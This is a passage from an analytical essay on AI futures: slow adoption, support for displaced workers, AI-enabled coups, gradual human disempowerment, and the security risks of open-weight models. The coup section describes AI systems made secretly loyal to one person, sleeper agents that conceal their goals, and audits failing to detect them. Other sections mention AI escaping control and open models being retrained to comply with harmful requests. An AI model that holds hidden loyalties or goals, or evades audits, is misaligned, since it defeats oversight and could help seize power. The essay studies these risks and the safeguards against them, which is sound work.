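A better model that doubled the gain per hour would raise the total to 1.75%. If people instead used the old model for a fifth of their working hours, at the same gain per hour, the total would be 5%. These are rough numbers from an earlier generation of AI, but they show why a country's economy could grow at an ordinary rate even with very capable models.

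The AI Futures Project objects that hours of AI use are a bad measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from AI in one short session. This is a fair objection for decisions at the top of a government, but it doesn't apply much to warehouse productivity.

### What a long gap would do

Slow adoption helps some people and hurts others, so well-informed people could easily disagree about whether it is good news. A payroll clerk aged 55 might reach retirement before the job disappears. Schools could work out how to set exams, and courts could decide who pays when an AI agent signs a bad contract. But patients would keep dying of sepsis that a working version of Epic's tool could have caught.

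Slow adoption can also make people less safe. The joint statement calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because defenders can use AI against cyber-attacks. Criminals can adopt new models without going through formal procurement. If they do so within weeks and hospitals take five years, hospitals will lack up-to-date defences against the newest attacks.

The gap between what AI companies and outsiders know about AI would also grow. A company that uses its best models internally would know what they can do, while outsiders would see an economy that looks much as it did before. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find the combination of rapid progress and slow adoption particularly worrying for this reason. Both sides of the joint statement agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they want the public to learn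 quickly about new capabilities, safety tests and incidents.

Other gaps could widen too. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that Americans who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already. Small and medium-sized firms, where adoption is hardest, employ 60% of the world's workers.

The delay might also end suddenly, as firms could spend several years learning what AI can do without replacing many people and then act on it all at once. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for economic downturns. American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. The low October figure fits this pattern, though it also fits a future in which AI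 never causes many layoffs.

### When to help displaced workers

Considering this future changes how a planner might support people who lose their jobs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to effects that governments observe, such as job losses. This is sensible if adoption is slow and steady, because a minister who sees the first layoffs still has years to act. It also avoids spending money on a problem that may never occur.

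If firms instead waited for a recession to lay people off, unemployment would rise too late to serve as a warning. It would look normal for years while AI became able to do more of people's work. Then perhaps one worker in 11 would need help within a short period, just as tax revenue fell and new jobs became scarce. A parliament that began debating a retraining scheme then would probably pass it after most of the layoffs.

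A government could prepare by passing a law now that automatically extends unemployment pay and funds retraining when a chosen indicator crosses a set level. The law would cost little while adoption stayed gradual. The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be a poor indicator because, as Lichtenberg points out, it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The unemployment rate would work better. The law would then also take effect in a recession unrelated to AI, but people who lost their jobs then would need the help just as much.

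## Who holds power when AI stays under control

Unemployment pay can replace a worker's wages but not the power to strike, which depends on the employer needing the worker. Optimistic scenarios often leave out such losses of power because they treat aligned AI as the happy ending. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, even if it does what its operators intend. Safety then depends largely on who the operators are and whether anyone can contest their decisions.

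### How a small group could take power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom have some power to refuse. Anthropic's warning about AI in authoritarian states is based on this limit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove it in established democracies too. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

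Their argument starts from the claim that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A president could press for military robots that put presidential orders above the law, and the country could rush to deploy them because of competition with other countries. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped with the coup.

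An AI system could also appear to serve the law while secretly working for one person. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, until the armed forces were using systems that shared it. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

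A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Few organisations can build leading models now, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number. Once AI does AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead. Its managers could then restrict access on security grounds and use millions of copies of the AI to work on propaganda, legal loopholes or new weapons. A coup wouldn't require control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

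Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a short story, set in 2030, in which AI works exactly as the man controlling it intends. Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence and gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. Security tests find nothing, because the project's abilities now exceed everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

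The proposed safeguards roughly match the steps of the argument:

| What makes a coup possible | What stands in the way today | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the people a ruler needs | Soldiers and officials can refuse | Limits on how much military AI one person can direct, and terms of service that software enforces |
| AI has hidden loyalties | Many researchers work on each system and could speak out | Audits for hidden loyalties, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training |
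| A few people keep the best AI | Rivals and regulators can use similar systems | Openness about what models can do, monitoring of their use, and government oversight |

### Objections to the coup argument

A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues concede this but argue that no leader could remove all of them alone. They also think some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, and the safeguards might keep that opportunity from arising.

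One commenter on the article worried that fear of a coup could itself encourage a grab for power. A government might install its own allies to supervise AI companies, or race China even faster. Another replied that only one person or a tiny group can win such a contest, so almost everyone would do better to prevent it. That is true, but leaders don't always see it that way. As the first commenter pointed out, the US and the Soviet Union both supported dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

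A further objection is that a human coup might prevent something worse. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a coup would destroy a share *c* of it but rule out an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is *r*, the coup is the lesser evil whenever *r* is greater than *c*. Someone who thinks a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 30% would have to prefer the coup.

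The best reply is that the 30% figure is too high for this comparison. Plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they can't ask many people to check it, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI does hand them power, alignment was probably going well. The risk of an AI takeover in those cases might have been only 5%, so the coup would sacrifice 10% of the future to avoid an expected loss of 5%. The coup might also fail to prevent an AI takeover, since rivalry between countries could continue and a misaligned system might keep a human ruler in place for as long as that was useful. Davidson also thinks that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover, which would make *c* greater than 1.

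Several of the safeguards work against both dangers, so policy depends less on settling this dispute. An audit that checks a model for loyalty to a chief executive could also reveal that the model has goals of its own.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions whether AI would keep authoritarian rulers secure. It predicts that AI agents will escape the rulers' control and that automation will leave more citizens unemployed and disaffected. Only the second prediction applies if AI stays under control, but a ruler with obedient robots would have less to fear from an angry crowd than one who depended on conscripts.

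Few scenario sets include a coup of this kind. In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, people lose the ability to refuse orders, and in Alex Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project, the head of a company takes over the world. *AI 2027* leaves open whether its ruling committee gives up power. The British sets include scenarios in which a few companies control safe AI, such as AI Disrupts the Workforce and Transformation Economy, but those companies sell it to customers and don't use it to seize the government.

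### How people could lose influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

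The economy is the simplest case. People can buy coffee because they earn money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn it too. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that kept people in charge of decisions might lose business to a faster competitor that didn't. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

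In Anthropic's extreme economic scenario, workers' share of income falls by a quarter by 2030. Kulveit and colleagues think it could eventually fall to zero.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give everyone else less attention. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

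Culture has depended on people too. A community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology often disappeared with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read most material could keep such ideologies going without human followers. Human culture might still flourish, but on the margins. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America, who in some ways have more means than ever to make and share their art but have little influence over the states they live in.

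Trying to fix one of these systems can put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy things again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Giving people shares in AI companies might not preserve their influence either. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal of capital when the industrial revolution began, and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

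People could lose power even if every AI system followed its instructions. One system might collect taxes correctly, another might prevent crime and a third might raise a company's profits, while the people affected had less and less say in how these things were done. In the milder version, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

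Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Limits on AI would mostly delay it, because a country that adopted them would give up some growth, and the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence.

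The comparison with oil states is informative, but it doesn't prove that people would lose their rights. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments listen to them closely because they vote. These examples suggest that strong institutions can protect people who aren't economically necessary. But Norway still needs workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so neither example shows what would happen if almost nobody's work was needed.

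### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the decline would not be smooth because people would fight it. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. His examples are the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. He imagines two political blocs forming, one of people whose jobs depend on AI companies and the other of people who have lost out.

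Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese government could control how companies use AI. An upheaval might even come before the technology people feared. He calls this a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society so much that it redirects or stops AI development.

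This is a good argument against a smooth decline, but a weaker one against the outcome. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power. Jedlička himself says the results of such conflicts are impossible to predict.

Timing is likely to be crucial. Screenwriters can win concessions by striking while studios need their scripts, but a strike would achieve nothing once AI wrote scripts that audiences liked just as much. Early protests might therefore protect people if they produced something lasting, such as a constitutional right to have a person decide certain cases. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, while Jedlička gives more weight to domestic politics. Neither measures how strong the competitive pressure would be.

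Most scenario sets end too soon to show people slowly losing influence. The UK's "Transformation Economy" shows the start of this, with AI that works as intended and replaces many workers, but its main story stops in 2030. CFG's ending "The cognitive revolution" comes closest, since people in it just approve what AI recommends, although some of its AI systems also pursue their own goals. In *AI 2040*, few Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Spreading power among more companies and countries would not by itself give the rest of the population much influence over any of them.

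### Powerful AI in many hands

Letting many people have powerful AI is an obvious defence against a coup. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists the spread of power as a benefit of open models, along with outside scrutiny, research and wider use.

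For this to end well, defenders have to fix weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them. Someone has to notice dangerous uses of AI, even though developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model. And society has to be able to recover from the attacks that succeed.

Open-weight models are now good enough at hacking to test the first condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as a closed model from February.

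Its successor, GLM-5.3, went further in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

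No immediate disaster followed, and a few weeks before the end of October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little seemed to have changed in over a month. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of its restricted Mythos model. So many critical security flaws were then disclosed that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

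He describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who merely visited it. Firefox's makers had a head start with Mythos, but this had not made all its users safe. Still, finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and an attacker would also have to get people to visit the site.

Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of instant catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about the long run, since companies may take months to discover a break-in. The rise in disclosures is also ambiguous. Developers can fix a flaw once someone reports it, and we can't tell from the number of reports whether attackers had already used the flaws or whether the AI that found them was open.

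### Who gains from an open release?

Keeping a model closed delays only the people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses this idea to compare the effects of an open release on different groups. Suppose that a group obtains a substitute, by theft or from a foreign company for instance, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is

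e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, the chance that an open release after one year would give a group something it lacked is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. For amateur criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, it is close to 100%.

An open release could help a volunteer who maintains important software more than it helps a foreign intelligence service, and still help amateur criminals most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage those criminals can do. The rates are assumed, not measured, and Commey finds that open release, closed access and two policies in between can each be best under some assumptions.

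One of the policies in between gives defenders the model first. Let μ be the rate at which they put protection in place, and τ the length of their head start in years. In this model, the chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need two months on average, μ is 6. With Commey's rate for attackers, a two-week head start, like the one Z.ai gave, works only 20% of the time, while a six-month head start works 84% of the time. The gap between closed and open models could also give defenders a head start if closed developers shared their best models with them immediately. A four-month gap would give defenders a 78% chance of success, but this would fall to 59% if the gap shrank to two months.

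### Can the other conditions hold?

Monitoring is harder with open models. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close a user's account, but nobody can apply these controls to a copy of an open model on a private computer. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model so that it complies with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about research on better safeguards but says that nobody knows how well they will work and that companies have little incentive to develop them.

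Governments would therefore have to watch for misuse at other points. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their models, but only at the right chokepoints. For biological weapons, one chokepoint could be the companies that make synthetic DNA, since they can check customers' orders.

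Resilience varies even more between kinds of attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A society might therefore cope with freely available hacking tools but not with a freely available system that designs biological viruses.

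Even for hacking, there are reasons to doubt that defence will keep up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early expert polling suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term, and points out that nobody can recall a model once it is released. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of such models to malicious groups. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* described a narrow window for societies to prepare while threats were still limited, and for software that window has looked narrower since October.

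On this evidence, the cyber security risks of open frontier models seem survivable if governments and companies spend heavily on defence, but the biological risks seem much greater. A plausible good future might have open models that are excellent at most things but lack the most dangerous biological skills. Developers could try to achieve this by leaving some material out of the training data, though determined groups might add it back through further training.

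CFG deliberately left out a scenario that combines powerful open models with no large-scale misuse, although "The agent economy" comes close. The Foresight Institute's d/acc future depends on that combination. RAND's coalition of democracies also has wide access, but only among allies. In the British scenarios, open access always comes with poor security.

### The case for a few controllers

Some people would prefer that only a few actors control the most capable AI. RAND's "The New '90s", CFG's "Licensed utopia" and Anthropic's scenario of a commanding American lead all present such concentration as good, at least for the country or alliance in charge.

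One reason is that a large lead can give a developer more time for alignment. The Centre for Future Generations adds that governments would find it easier to intervene. Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one does so is 64% with 20 developers (1 − 0.95^20) and 14% with three. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can also monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

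Concentrating control of AI in a few companies might slow the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They expect firms and governments to cut people out of decisions because their competitors do. A few licensed companies without serious competition could keep people involved without falling behind, though they would also have less need to please customers.

A system with few controllers works well only while they behave well. Commey points out that controlled access can also bring large losses, for example if politicians capture the provider or its service fails. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to 2025 figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), so one failure could affect many firms at once. A government that behaved well at home could still ignore everyone abroad. For that reason,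 one commenter on Davidson and colleagues' article would accept only United Nations control of such powerful AI.

Defenders of concentration could meet some of these objections by separating who builds AI from who uses and inspects it. For example, five licensed companies could develop the most capable models while courts, opposition parties and foreign inspectors had access to the same versions as the government. This would keep dangerous models off private computers without giving anyone exclusive access. Scenarios that vary concentration along a single axis leave out this arrangement, because it combines concentrated development with widespread access. The arrangement would still need strict limits on military AI, since access to the same models would not protect a parliament from robots that obeyed only the president.
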